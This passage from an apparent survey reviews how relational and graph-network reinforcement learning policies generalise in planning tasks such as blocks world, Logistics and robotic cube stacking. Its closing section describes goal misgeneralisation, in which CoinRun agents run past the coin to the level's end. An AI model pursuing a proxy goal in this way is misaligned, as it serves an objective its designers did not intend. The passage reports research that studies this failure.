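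A likely reason is that these networks add up their messages. In a fully connected graph, each extra block adds a message to every sum, whereas a block touches only a few others, however tall the tower is. Hamrick and colleagues did not test this explanation by replacing the sum with a maximum.

The list of contacts also made the choice of action easier. The sparse network could only apply glue where blocks touched, while 31% of the fully connected network's attempts were invalid, for example because the blocks were not in contact. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of better links from the benefit of fewer useless actions. A supervised test provided separate evidence that messages need to travel through the tower. An extra round of message passing greatly improved predictions of which contacts needed glue, since a joint near the bottom can depend on blocks higher up.

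### Longer chains of keys and locks

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) compared two networks, neither of which received a list of objects, on Box-World, a game set in a room of 12 × 12 pixels. A loose key opens a box with a lock of the same colour. That box contains another key, and so on until one box contains a gem. Some boxes lead to dead ends, and opening one ends the level.

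Both policies began with convolutional layers, which turn the image into a grid of positions. One then applied self-attention between all positions, while the control applied more convolutions, which combine only nearby positions. Both policies trained on levels that required opening one to four boxes.

| Levels | With attention | Convolutions only |
|---|---|---|
| Training | More than 98% | Less than 75% |
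| 6 boxes to open | More than 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes to open | More than 88% | 0% |
| New key and lock combinations | 97% | 13% |

This difference arises because attention compares distant positions in one step, which suits a game where a key and its lock can be anywhere in the room. In one part of the trained network, the attention from each key went mostly to the locks it could open. Shared weights can't explain the difference, because convolutions also share weights across positions, and a list of objects or relations can't explain it, because neither network had one.

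The control was already worse in training, so some of the gap on longer levels comes from poorer learning rather than poorer generalisation. But its fall from around 75% to 5% is far steeper than the attention network's.

The test also differs from adding blocks. Longer levels need more steps and more matching pairs, but the room stays the same size, so the number of positions in the attention layer never changes. The "new" combinations had appeared in training, but only on paths to dead ends, so the policy had never needed them to reach the gem.

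The evidence was weaker when Zambaldi and colleagues changed the number of objects the policy controlled. They trained policies to collect minerals with two soldiers in the video game StarCraft II and tested them with five. The best attention policy generalised better than the best baseline policy, but results varied widely between training runs, and the advantage shrank with larger networks.

*A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (2020) found much less generalisation in a simplified Box-World. Networks had to tell images with an unbroken chain of keys and locks from images with a broken one. They trained on chains of length one and two, and most did badly even on chains of length three. A network designed to compare objects did best, but not much better than guessing. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the task was classification and the training range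 was narrower, but it shows that comparing pairs of objects doesn't guarantee that a network learns to follow longer chains.

### What newer comparisons add

A graph network has to learn one policy for a whole domain, while an MLP can specialise in a single instance. Nyberg and Johnson tested whether this hurts the graph network's performance. In each of eight domains with ten instances, they trained a graph policy on some of the instances and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a separate MLP on each test instance. The average scores of the graph policies and the MLPs were not significantly different.

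The average doesn't show how widely scores vary between domains. The table gives scores on test instances for five of the eight domains, where 1 is best and a score near 0 is no better than acting at random or doing nothing. The last column gives scores for the same kind of graph network trained by imitating a planner instead of by reinforcement learning.

| Domain | Graph policy | MLP for each instance | Graph policy by imitation |
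|---|---|---|---|
| SysAdmin | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Traffic | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Academic advising | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Navigation | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Elevators | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

In the elevators domain, the graph network learned a good policy for unseen instances by imitation, but reinforcement learning failed to find one. A failure to generalise can therefore come from the training method even when the network can represent a good policy. In academic advising, imitation did worse than reinforcement learning, probably because the planner it copied did poorly on some instances.

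Nyberg and Johnson drew their training and test instances at random from the same ten instances, so they tested generalization to new instances more than to larger ones. Their policy first chooses the type of action and then the object. They took this idea from Janisch's work, but their version allows at most one object per action, so it could not handle move(x,y).

*GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same kind of step-by-step choice in a network that can act in domains it has never trained on. The network first picks a type of action, then each object the action needs. Its input includes the state, the goal and a description of the domain's rules. The names of predicates and actions don't affect the network. It relies on their roles, such as which actions make an atom true and which require it to be true. It can therefore treat picking up a ball in one domain and boarding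 a passenger in another similarly.

Training used a planner's solutions rather than reinforcement learning. A single network trained on seven domains solved 58.3% of their test instances, almost the same as the 59.3% for separate networks trained on one domain each. On large instances from a domain left out of training, it solved 22.6% on average, compared with 3.3% for random choices.

Explicit relations made most of the difference here. Mangannavar and colleagues also tested a version without the links that show which actions produce what other actions need. It shared its weights in the same way and received the same objects, but solved only 0.6%. That version also lacked some information about which objects and actions mattered to the goal, so the missing links may not explain the whole gap.

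## Can reinforcement learning find a policy that solves every instance?

A two-line rule solves blocks world at every size, so a general policy exists. At a September 2023 conference, Ståhlberg and colleagues reported how close ordinary reinforcement learning comes to finding general policies for blocks world and eight other planning domains. They aimed to solve nearly all test instances in every domain, and where they fell short, they tried to explain and fix the failure.

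### Training on one move at a time

The policy scores the states that the legal moves lead to. Its graph neural network sends messages through atoms instead of along links between pairs of objects. For the atom on(a,b), a small MLP specific to the predicate "on" takes the vectors for a and b and produces a message for each. The upper and lower blocks therefore receive different information, and the method works for predicates with any number of arguments. Goal atoms have their own predicates.

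After 30 rounds of messages, the network describes each object with 64 numbers. To score a move, it compares each object's numbers before and after the move, adds up the results over all objects and turns the total into a score. Softmax then converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities.

The training algorithm is an actor-critic method. It trains the policy (the actor) together with an estimate V(s) of how many steps the policy needs from state s (the critic). Each update has four steps:

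1. Pick a training instance at random.
2. Pick one of its non-goal states, s, with every state equally likely.
3. Let the policy choose a successor state, s′.
4. Calculate δ = 1 + γV(s′) − V(s), where the discount γ is 0.999, and adjust both parts.

Suppose the critic estimates 6 steps from s and 4 from s′. Then δ is about −1, so the move was one step better than estimated. The algorithm makes that move more likely and lowers its estimate for s. It then picks a new random state instead of continuing from s′. A second version considers all successors of s at once, which often makes training faster.

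Most reinforcement learning follows the policy for many moves before restarting. Ståhlberg and colleagues tried this in Gripper with runs of 4, 8, 12 and 14 moves, but single moves worked best. They had the same trouble with PPO, a widely used algorithm, even after tuning it. They argue that a general policy has no privileged starting states. Long runs concentrate training on the states that the current policy visits, which is also how the bad habits described by Suau and colleagues arise.

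Picking states uniformly also avoids the exploration problem, because each state next to the goal is picked as often as any other. But the program first has to list every state of every training instance, so Ståhlberg and colleagues limited each instance to 200,000 transitions. If picking up a block and putting it down are separate steps, an instance with seven blocks has about 187,000 transitions and one with eight has about 2.1 million, so they could train on at most seven blocks.

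### Perfect in blocks world, poor in Logistics

After training on instances with four to seven blocks, the policy solved all 23 single-tower tests and all 26 multiple-tower tests, the largest with 20 blocks. A conventional planner found the shortest plans for 16 instances in each set. On those instances, the policy took a total of 478 steps for the single towers, compared with a minimum of 476, and 450 for the multiple towers, compared with a minimum of 448. It gave its chosen move a probability of almost 100% every time, so its successes were not due to chance.

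Results varied more in the other domains. The table shows the share of test instances that each version of the algorithm solved. As before, each policy either sampled its moves according to their probabilities ("random") or moved to the most probable unvisited state ("top").

| Domain | Instances | One successor, random | One successor, top | All successors, random | All successors, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
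| Visitall (visit squares of a grid) | 24 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Miconic (a lift with passengers) | 30 | 97% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Delivery | 24 | 88% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Gripper | 20 | 85% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanner | 22 | 82% | 82% | 68% | 68% |
| Reward (collect items in a maze) | 15 | 87% | 40% | 47% | 80% |
| Grid (keys and locked doors) | 14 | 36% | 71% | 43% | 79% |
| Logistics | 22 | 14% | 77% | 0% | 36% |

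Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute the failures in the last four domains mainly to what the network can express and the objective it was trained to optimise. They changed both and kept the same basic algorithm.

### Relations that need three variables

A GNN of this kind can recognise only properties that two-variable logic with counting (C₂) can express. A C₂ formula can use the variables x and y any number of times and can include phrases such as "at least three", but it can't use a third variable. For example, "some clear block is on x" needs only x and y.

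The relation between a key and the locks it opens needs three variables. Key k opens lock l if there is a shape s that both k and l have. The network stores numbers only for individual objects, so it can record that a key matches the shape of some lock, but not which lock.

In Logistics, the missing relation is whether a package is already in its destination city. For example, two otherwise identical cities might each contain one truck carrying one package. In one state, each package's destination is elsewhere in its current city. In the other, each package's destination is in the opposite city, so it has to fly there. In both states, every package is in one truck and has one destination, and every city contains one truck and one destination. The messages are therefore the same, and the network gives both states the same value, although the second needs a much longer plan.

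Ståhlberg and colleagues fixed this by adding a derived predicate, calculated from the existing ones, that marks packages that are in the correct city. Coverage in Logistics rose from 36% to 91% for the version that considers all successors. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) had already used derived atoms this way.

According to *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024), symbolic methods that build features from a domain's predicates have limits similar to those of neural networks. Fern and colleagues' rule learner failed in Logistics for the same reason. In both cases, someone has to identify the missing concept and define it by hand.

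### Shortest plans and dead ends

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that gives the shortest plans on average. In Logistics and Grid, finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no compact policy is likely to be optimal on every instance. A network can still learn patterns that happen to give the shortest plans on small training instances, but those patterns may fail on larger ones, so the goal of optimality can conflict with the goal of generality.

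The remedy was to have the policy maximise its probability of reaching the goal without entering a cycle, instead of minimising the number of steps. A move counted as progress only if it reduced the critic's estimate by more than 0.75 steps. With the derived predicate and the new objective, the policy solved all 22 Logistics instances. Where the shortest plans were known, its plans were 11% longer. With the derived predicate alone, they had been about four and a half times as long as the shortest.

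Optimal planning is also NP-hard in blocks world, so Ståhlberg and colleagues were surprised to get full coverage there without changing the cost. However, random instances with 20 blocks may contain few of the overlapping deadlocks that make optimal planning hard.

The policy fails in Spanner for another reason. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and can't go back for any left behind. The policy failed when the tests had more spanners or nuts than the training instances, although C₂ can express what the policy needs to recognise these dead ends. When Ståhlberg and colleagues replaced the critic with a table of exact values, in which every dead end has a value of 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000, the policy solved every test. This suggests that ordinary training had visited dead ends too rarely. However, a table only works for small training instances,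 and this approach succeeded in only one other domain, Visitall.

They expected the Logistics repairs to work in Grid too, but did not test this because their generator produced too many trivial or unsolvable instances. In Reward, distance causes the problem.

### How many layers does a policy need?

Information moves one step per layer, so a GNN with 30 layers can't calculate a shortest path longer than 30 steps. In the Reward domain, the nearest item was sometimes too far away for the policy to find a path to it. Ståhlberg and colleagues report no fix. More layers would extend the range, but large enough instances can still require longer paths than any fixed number of layers can cover.

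In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) calculated how large a network needs to be by reasoning backwards from the goal. To clear block b, the policy must first remove the block on top of it, a. To remove a, it must first clear a, and so on up the tower. A network can carry out one stage of this reasoning per layer, so its depth must grow with the number of blocks above b. Its breadth, the largest number of objects it processes together, depends on how many earlier subgoals the policy must preserve while working on the next.

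The analysis covers six domains, each with a single-atom goal. Blocks world, Logistics, Gripper, Rovers and a lift domain need only a fixed breadth, whatever the number of objects. Of these, only Gripper also needs only a fixed depth. Sokoban has no fixed breadth or depth, because several boxes may block the way and no simple rule determines which to move first. The proofs show that networks of the calculated size are large enough, but smaller ones might also work.

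Mao and colleagues then trained networks to test these predictions. In one task, the policy had to find three objects that matched in a chain, which takes two stages of reasoning. A one-layer network succeeded 20% of the time with 10 objects and never with 50. A two-layer network always succeeded, even with five times as many objects as in training. In a version of Logistics with only roads, a three-layer network solved every instance with 10 cities but only 23% with 50. A network whose depth grew with the number of cities solved them all.

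In blocks world, where the task was to clear one block, both the fixed and growing networks always succeeded, but their plans differed in length. With 50 blocks, the three-layer network averaged 15.7 steps and the deeper one 3.5. A policy without information from far up a tower can still put clear blocks on the table until the right one is free. Too few layers therefore tend to lead to wasted moves in this task, but in Logistics they can prevent a policy from finding the route at all.

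A better input predicate can also reduce the number of layers the network needs. If the input includes above(x,y), meaning that x is anywhere above y in the same tower, the network can find the top block in one stage, as Dong and colleagues' network could.

### Networks that store pairs of objects

One way to get beyond C₂ is to store numbers for every group of three objects, but 50 objects form 125,000 ordered triples. In *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024) instead store numbers for the 2,500 ordered pairs. They also add "triangle" atoms that let pairs with an object in common exchange information. For example, (key, lock) can combine information from (key, shape) and (shape, lock). To limit the number of triangles, the simplest version uses only pairs of objects that already appear together in an atom.

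The networks learned from optimal values for small instances, not by reinforcement learning, so the comparison mainly tests the networks. It also includes an edge transformer, which combines pairs too but uses attention. The table gives coverage on larger test instances.

| Domain | Ordinary GNN | Pairs | Pairs and triangles | Edge transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, one tower | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
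| Gripper | 100% | 100% | 61% | 22% |
| Logistics | 50% | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Grid | 45% | 60% | 75% | 5% |
| Visitall with coordinates | 25% | 75% | 100% | 15% |

Adding triangles improved results in Logistics, where pairs alone gave no benefit. In Gripper, triangles reduced coverage, probably because the extra messages slowed training, which may not have finished. The edge transformer can in theory express the necessary relations, but it did poorly. The paper suggests this is because its attention weights depend on the number of objects, which is consistent with the dilution of attention described earlier.

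The Visitall results also show how much the choice of predicates matters. The ordinary GNN solved 82% of instances when every square was an object, but only 25% when atoms described squares by their row and column. The task was otherwise much the same, but the GNN did worse because finding neighbouring squares now required combining three objects.

Storing pairs becomes expensive on large instances. With 488 blocks there are 238,144 pairs, before the network adds any triangles.

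### Learning without listing every state

When training instances are too large for the program to list all their states, it needs another way to find successful examples. In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) get them from failed attempts. If the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c, and the policy only gets a onto b, the program stores the attempt as a success for the easier goal on(a,b). A second version also stores successes with other blocks, so putting d on e counts as a success for the goal on(d,e). As the policy improves, it achieves larger parts of the original goals, so the stored examples get harder. Ståhlberg and Geffner report that the method scales to instances with billions of states.

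This relabelling works best when a goal can be split into useful parts, which is not the case in many puzzles. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* instead uses a search program to find the examples. The network learns to predict Q-values (a Q-function), and training repeats a cycle:

1. A search program explores a training instance, giving priority to actions with high predicted Q-values. Unlike a policy, it can return to an earlier state and try something else.
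2. If it reaches the goal, the length of the plan sets a minimum for the Q-values along that route. Dead ends receive a fixed penalty.
3. The program uses these results to improve the Q-function, which guides the next search.

The program most often revisits instances it can solve but only by exploring unnecessary states. After training with fewer than 30 blocks, the Q-function solved instances with 488 blocks without search at test time. This is strong evidence that a policy can extrapolate far beyond its training range when better exploration supplies the examples.

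### Learning from a planner's examples

A planner can also supply the training examples directly. Müller and colleagues trained Q-functions on optimal plans for 2 to 16 blocks, but their first attempt failed at about five blocks. The network accurately predicted the Q-values of the planner's actions but often gave the alternatives the same value, so it couldn't reliably pick the right one. The plans contained no information about the actions the planner didn't choose.

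The solution was to penalise the network whenever its predicted step count for a rejected action was less than one step above the optimum. This raised the number of blocks the policy could handle on the scaling test from 5 to about 55, and the resulting policy is the one that solved 71 of the 90 competition instances. The 30-layer limit may matter less here than one would expect from the number of blocks. If all arrangements are equally likely, 488 blocks form about 22 towers, averaging about 22 blocks high.

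In *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to predict the next state in a planner's solution. At test time, their program lists the states that legal moves can reach and chooses the one closest to the prediction. It describes each state by counting local patterns of objects and relations, so the description has the same length for any number of blocks.

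Gupta and colleagues trained on only nine blocks world instances, with four to seven blocks, and solved 50% of instances with 9 to 17 blocks. A transformer designed to ignore object names solved 13%. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the pattern counts with fixed slots for each block, their coverage fell to zero. They also solved none of the larger Logistics instances. The 2023 actor-critic policy did much better over almost the same range of blocks, but it had access to every state of its training instances.

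### Looking several moves ahead

In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) let the policy jump several moves at once. Before each decision, a small search explores the states ahead, keeping a state only if it makes some atom true for the first time in that search. The policy then picks one of these states and carries out all the moves leading to it. In Delivery, for example, the policy can pick up a package in one jump and deliver it in another, however large the grid is. Because the search finds the steps in between, the network no longer needs to express every relation involved in them.

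With 488 blocks, there are 237,656 possible atoms of the form on(x,y), so even this limited search becomes slow. The team therefore made the search ignore one of the two names at a time, checking whether x has been on any block before and whether any block has been on y. That leaves 976 facts to track, plus the goal atoms, which it still checks in full. They also described each future state only by the atoms that change, so the network can score all of these states in one pass.

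After training with up to 20 blocks, the policy solved all 90 competition instances. The table compares it with the other learned policies. The policy without lookahead comes from the same experiment.

| Method | Blocks in training | Blocks in test | Limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic, single moves | 4–7 | 8–20 | 10,000 steps | 49 of 49 |
| Predicted next states | 4–7 | 9–17 | 10 steps per object, at least 100 | 50% |
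| Q-function from optimal plans | 2–16 | 5–488 | 1 minute | 71 of 90 |
| Q-function, no lookahead | Up to 20 | 5–488 | 15 minutes, 1,000 steps | 76 of 90 |
| Q-function with lookahead | Up to 20 | 5–488 | 60 minutes, 1,000 jumps | 90 of 90 |

The limits may exaggerate the benefit of lookahead. In a random instance with 488 blocks, nearly every block has to move, and each move takes two steps. That is already almost 1,000 steps, so the policy without lookahead had almost no chance of solving the largest instances. The same limit is much less restrictive for the policy with lookahead, because a jump can cover several steps.

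The lookahead policy solved 668 of 900 instances across all ten competition domains. The conventional planner LAMA solved 586, with an hour and 90 GB of memory per instance. The lookahead policy also solved every test instance in separate versions of Logistics and Grid, the two domains where the 2023 policy had lacked the necessary relations.

It did badly in two competition domains, solving only 13 of 90 Sokoban instances, where LAMA solved 44, and none in Floortile, where robots must paint a floor without trapping themselves. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the Floortile result to training, since failed attempts rarely contain useful examples of how to avoid a dead end. The results of Müller and colleagues support this explanation. Their policy, which used a similar network but learned from optimal plans, solved 37.8% of the Floortile tests.

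### High coverage is not a proof

As with the smaller test sets, even solving 90 instances out of 90 does not rule out failures on other instances. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of solving all 90. Aichmüller and colleagues also tested five trained versions of each policy and reported the best result, which makes a perfect score more likely.

Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, give three conditions that together guarantee that a policy solves an instance:

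- It is closed, meaning that it always has a move to make until it reaches the goal.
- It is safe, meaning that it never enters a dead end.
- It is acyclic, meaning that it can't go on for ever.

Failures of the third condition do not show up in many of the tests above. Müller et al. and Aichmüller et al. do not let a policy return to a state it has visited, which prevents any loop it would otherwise enter. The 2023 blocks world result is stronger in this respect, because the policy also solved every test when it was allowed to revisit states.

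Bonet and Geffner show how a proof can work, using a policy that clears a given block A. Let n be the number of blocks above A. The policy has two rules:

1. If the gripper is empty and n is above zero, pick up a block so that n falls.
2. If the gripper is holding a block, put it down without changing n.

A's tower always has a clear block at the top and the table always has room, so the policy is closed. Blocks world has no dead ends, so the policy is safe. It must finish because n falls with every pick-up and never rises. This argument applies to any number of blocks. If the second rule allowed n to change, the policy could put the same block back above A forever. A test might not reveal this flaw, because a policy that chose randomly among the permitted moves would usually succeed eventually.

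Their program learns such rules from a planner's example plans. It chooses features in a way that rules out endless loops on every instance in the domain. It then adds examples until the policy is closed and safe on the training instances, but extending those two properties to all instances still takes a separate argument. Earlier symbolic methods could handle only hundreds of states and features, while the new one can handle millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features, which also lets it include relations beyond C₂. The neural policies have no comparable set of rules to check, so the evidence that they are general still comes from tests.

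## What happens when the goal is new?

The general policies above take the goal as input along with the state, so they can be used for different goals without further training. Many other policies take only the state as input. Their goal is specified only by the reward used to train them, so they have to be retrained for any other goal.

Suppose such a policy has learned to build a tower with a on b and b on c, and all three blocks are on the table. The right first move is to put b on c. For the reverse tower, with c on b and b on a, the right first move is to put b on a. The policy gets the same input in both cases, so it gives the same output, which can be right for only one goal.

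The learned Q-values are also wrong for the new goal. With a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for completing the tower, putting b on c is worth 0.9 under the old goal but 0.81 under the new one, where it wastes a move. What the network learned about legal moves still holds, but the network doesn't store it separately from the values, so it has to be retrained from scratch. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning through Goal- and Policy Parametrization* (Driessens, Ramon and Croonenborghs) calls this one of the biggest drawbacks of reinforcement learning.

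### Three ways to make the goal an input

The table shows one goal, a on b and b on c, encoded in three ways. Positions are in metres, and each cube is 4 cm wide.

| Encoding | The goal as the network receives it |
|---|---|
| A position for each object | a: (0.40, 0.10, 0.10); b: (0.40, 0.10, 0.06); c: (0.40, 0.10, 0.02) |
| Goal edges in a graph | An edge labelled "goal" from a to b, and another from b to c |
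| Goal copies of predicates | on_G(a,b), on_G(b,c) |

Positions suit robots, which have to put each cube in a particular place. They also fix where on the table the tower should stand, which the original goal left open. But the relations between blocks are only implicit, so the network has to infer from the heights that b belongs on c and that c must therefore be in place first.

Goal edges represent the goal's relations directly. The graph also contains edges for the current arrangement, and the network uses different weights for the two kinds of edge. In the earlier message-passing example, each block received a message along a goal edge from the block it belonged on.

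Ståhlberg and colleagues add the goal atoms to the atoms of the state, writing them with goal copies of the predicates. A state satisfies the goal if, for every goal atom such as on_G(a,b), it also contains on(a,b). For two-argument relations, this gives the network the same information as goal edges, but it also works for other predicates. For example, clear_G(c) means that nothing may be on c at the end.

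A network with separate weights for on and on_G has to learn how the two predicates are related. Driessens and colleagues similarly warn that, for symbolic learners, a goal written with onTopOf(X,Y) is of little use to an agent whose states use on(X,Y) unless the agent knows that the two mean the same.

A policy that receives the goal as input can still fail on new goals if the goal never varied in training. If every training goal is on_G(a,b), the policy can earn full reward while ignoring that input.

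### From renamed blocks to unknown relations

New goals differ in how much of the training still applies to them. The table lists four kinds, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| New goal | Seen in training | Example of a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, renamed blocks | a on b on c, from three blocks on the table | c on a on b, from the same start |
| More conditions of a known kind | Towers of up to four blocks | A tower of eight |
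| New structure | One tower | Two towers side by side |
| New relation | Goals that use only on | left_of(a,b) |

A permutation-invariant policy needs no extra training for goals that only rename the blocks. If all the blocks start on the table, every single-tower goal is a renaming of every other, so a policy that learns to build a five-block tower in one order can build it in all 120. As before, the renaming must also fit the starting arrangement.

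Relational reinforcement learning achieved this with parametrised goals. Instead of learning to put block 3 on block 5, the program learns to put A on B, where A and B can be any two blocks. Driessens and colleagues show a decision tree for this task that works for any two blocks and any number of others. It tests whether A and B are clear, and whether the block it might move is above one of them. Without the predicate above(X,Y), using only on and clear, the program can still find an optimal policy, but its tree doesn't transfer as easily to other numbers of blocks.

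When a new goal has more conditions than the training goals, each goal atom keeps its meaning, but the atoms can interfere with one another. A tower of eight blocks has seven `on` atoms, which the policy must achieve from the bottom up. The plan is also longer, so the causes of failure described earlier apply even though no single condition is new.

A learned policy can fail when the goal has a structure that was absent from training. A policy trained only on single towers might learn to keep adding the next block to the tower it is building. If the goal is two towers, this rule gives no next move once the first is complete. Nothing in training required a more general rule. Gupta and Nau's rule does not have this problem because it depends only on whether each block is in place.

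There is less evidence on transfer to new goals than the scores suggest. Ståhlberg and colleagues reached full coverage on both single and multiple towers, but treated these as two domains and trained a policy for each. Li and colleagues tested transfer more directly with a robot policy that built pyramids after training on towers.

Driessens and colleagues also found that parametrised policies transfer easily only between goals with the same structure. They suggest starting the tree with a general goal(X), so that a program could learn both "build one large stack" and "put X on Y" in one tree. This makes the first round of learning harder but leaves less to learn for each new task. They also propose operations for repairing an old tree by splitting, replacing or removing individual questions while keeping the branches that still apply, but they report no experiments with these operations.

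If a goal uses a relation that never appeared in training, such as left_of, a network with separate weights for each predicate has only random initial weights for it, like the MLP's weights for a fifth block. The same can happen with a familiar predicate. If clear describes states in training but never appears in a goal, the weights for clear_G, its goal version, are untrained. Mangannavar and colleagues' network partly avoids this problem by relying on each predicate's role in the actions, but it still failed on most large instances in an unfamiliar domain.

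### One value function for all goals

A universal value function takes the goal as an extra input, so one network learns V(s,g) for every pair of state and goal instead of V(s) for a single goal. In the version that Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, use, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. If the shortest route takes d steps, the optimal value is

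V(s,g) = γᵈ

where γ is the discount. Since a detour can't be shorter than the shortest route, any intermediate state w satisfies

V(s,g) ≥ V(s,w) × V(w,g)

Sussman's anomaly takes three moves to solve, so with a discount of 0.9 its starting state has a value of 0.729. If w is the state with all blocks on the table, the two values on the right are 0.9 and 0.81. Their product is also 0.729 because w is on a shortest route. If w is the state with b on c while c is still on a, the goal is four moves from w, and the product is only 0.59.

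The formula lets an algorithm combine its estimates for two short routes into an estimate for a longer one, even if no attempt followed the whole route. It assumes that actions have predictable results, and it doesn't guarantee that the network will be accurate for goals unlike those in its training.

### Learning from the wrong result

Giving a policy a goal doesn't help it reach that goal for the first time. Hindsight relabelling, which Jeon and Lee trace to 2017 work by Andrychowicz and colleagues, treats a failed attempt as a success for a goal it did reach. Ståhlberg and Geffner's program, described earlier, used this method to learn from partly built towers.

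With 20 blocks, random moves build one particular tower of 20 about once every 6 × 10²¹ moves, but they build a tower of 20 in any order about once every 2,600 moves. Both figures come from counting the legal moves in every arrangement, as before. With relabelling, each of these towers counts as a success, and a permutation-invariant network can apply what it learns from one order to all the others.

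But relabelling can only use results that occur. A robot arm that moves at random may push cubes around the table but will almost never stack one on another, so the relabelled goals will almost never include a stack. The examples also tend to cover short distances, because an early policy rarely gets far. Jeon and Lee divide each recorded route into ever shorter segments for training, and just over half of the segments are a single step long. They found that networks trained only on these segments did poorly on distant goals.

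Some training therefore also uses goals from other attempts. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) trains the value function with half of the goals taken from later in the same recording, 30% from random states in the whole dataset, and 20% from the current state. A random goal may combine conditions that no single recording achieved, so the program can't just copy a successful route.

### Moving, swapping and stacking cubes

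OGBench is a set of simulated tasks for goal-conditioned policies that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. In its cube tasks, a robot arm has to arrange one to four cubes. The recordings come from a script that repeatedly picks up a random cube and puts it somewhere else or on another cube, so they include stacking, which random movements would almost never produce.

Each goal is a complete state, including the pose of the arm, but success depends only on the cubes' positions. The state takes 28 numbers for one cube and nine more for each additional cube, so each number of cubes needs a separately trained network. The tests therefore measure how well a network handles new goals, but not how well it handles a new number of cubes.

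Park and colleagues tested six methods on five goals for each cube count. The table gives success rates with two cubes for two of the methods, one that uses Q-learning and one that has two levels. In the two-level method, a high-level policy picks a nearby subgoal and a low-level policy tries to reach it. (*Drifting Field Policy* (2026) identifies which of the numbered goals are the double moves and the swap.)

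| Goal with two cubes | Q-learning, from positions | Two levels, from positions | Two levels, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one cube | 74% | 22% | 91% |
| Move both cubes, first layout | 55% | 4% | 54% |
| Move both cubes, second layout | 45% | 3% | 40% |
| Swap two cubes | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Stack two cubes | 23% | 2% | 11% |

Stacking was harder than moving both cubes, and swapping was the hardest, with none of the six methods succeeding more than 7% of the time. A swap is a small version of Gupta and Nau's deadlock, since one cube must stop somewhere that isn't part of the goal. Separating stacking from rearrangement is useful because stacking needs more precise control, while a rearrangement can be hard because it needs a less direct plan.

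With three cubes, the best position-based method reached 19% on the easiest goal and at most 2% on the others. With four, all position-based methods scored zero on every goal. Image-based policies did well on the easiest goals, reaching up to 98% with three cubes and 66% with four, but never exceeded 7% on any other goal. Scores on stacking never exceeded 1% with three or four cubes.

Even a high success rate can be misleading if some goals require little movement, so it needs a baseline. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) used single-cube tests, different from those in the table, and found that doing nothing succeeded 56% of the time when goals were 25 steps away and 45% when they were 100 steps away. A planner that scored 74% on the nearer goals therefore achieved only about 41% of the possible improvement over doing nothing.

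### Eight cubes and a billion steps

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data would help, using eight cubes and up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times the usual amount. Four standard methods still failed completely, even though the paper gave the networks exact positions and removed goals that might fall outside the range of the data. Much larger networks, with up to 591 million weights, did not solve the problem either.

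Since the test excluded the most unfamiliar goals, novelty is unlikely to be the main reason for these failures. Park and colleagues attribute them to the number of steps needed to reach the goal. A value function usually learns the value of each state from its own estimate for the next state, so errors can accumulate over those steps.

They tested this explanation with a simulated combination lock. The lock has up to 4,096 states. In each one the agent must choose the right one of two actions, and any mistake sends it back to the start. One version learned from the estimate one step ahead, and the other from the estimate 64 steps ahead. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version was much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Changing the network size or learning rate helped little.

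Long routes also make the policy harder to learn, because the right movement now can depend in a complicated way on a distant goal. Park and colleagues' solution, SHARSA, works in three steps:

1. A high-level policy, trained to imitate the recordings, proposes several subgoals.
2. A value function picks the most promising one.
3. A low-level policy moves the arm towards it.

With eight cubes, only methods that use subgoals had any success. Mattes and colleagues report that these methods average at most 36% over five goals, with almost all of the successes on rearrangement goals rather than the two stacking goals. Subgoals therefore help a policy carry out a long series of familiar moves, but policies that use them still almost always fail at stacking.

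Jeon and Lee reduce the accumulation of errors in another way. Their method repeatedly splits a recorded route in half until each piece is one step long. It learns the values of the short pieces first, then multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. A route of 1,000 steps needs only about ten rounds of combination, whereas one-step learning may need 1,000. A second part of the training joins pieces of different recordings to find shorter routes. On five of the hardest OGBench tasks, this raised the best average score from 55 to 64, though the average doesn't show whether stacking improved.

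### Failing at the goal or pursuing another one

A success rate of zero can result from two different failures. Suppose a policy trained on single towers has to build two towers of three blocks. It might incompetently move blocks back and forth until time runs out, or it might pursue the wrong goal competently by building one tower of six. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation.

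The best-known example comes from CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe and colleagues used. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward during training, so nothing had taught the agents to prefer the coin.

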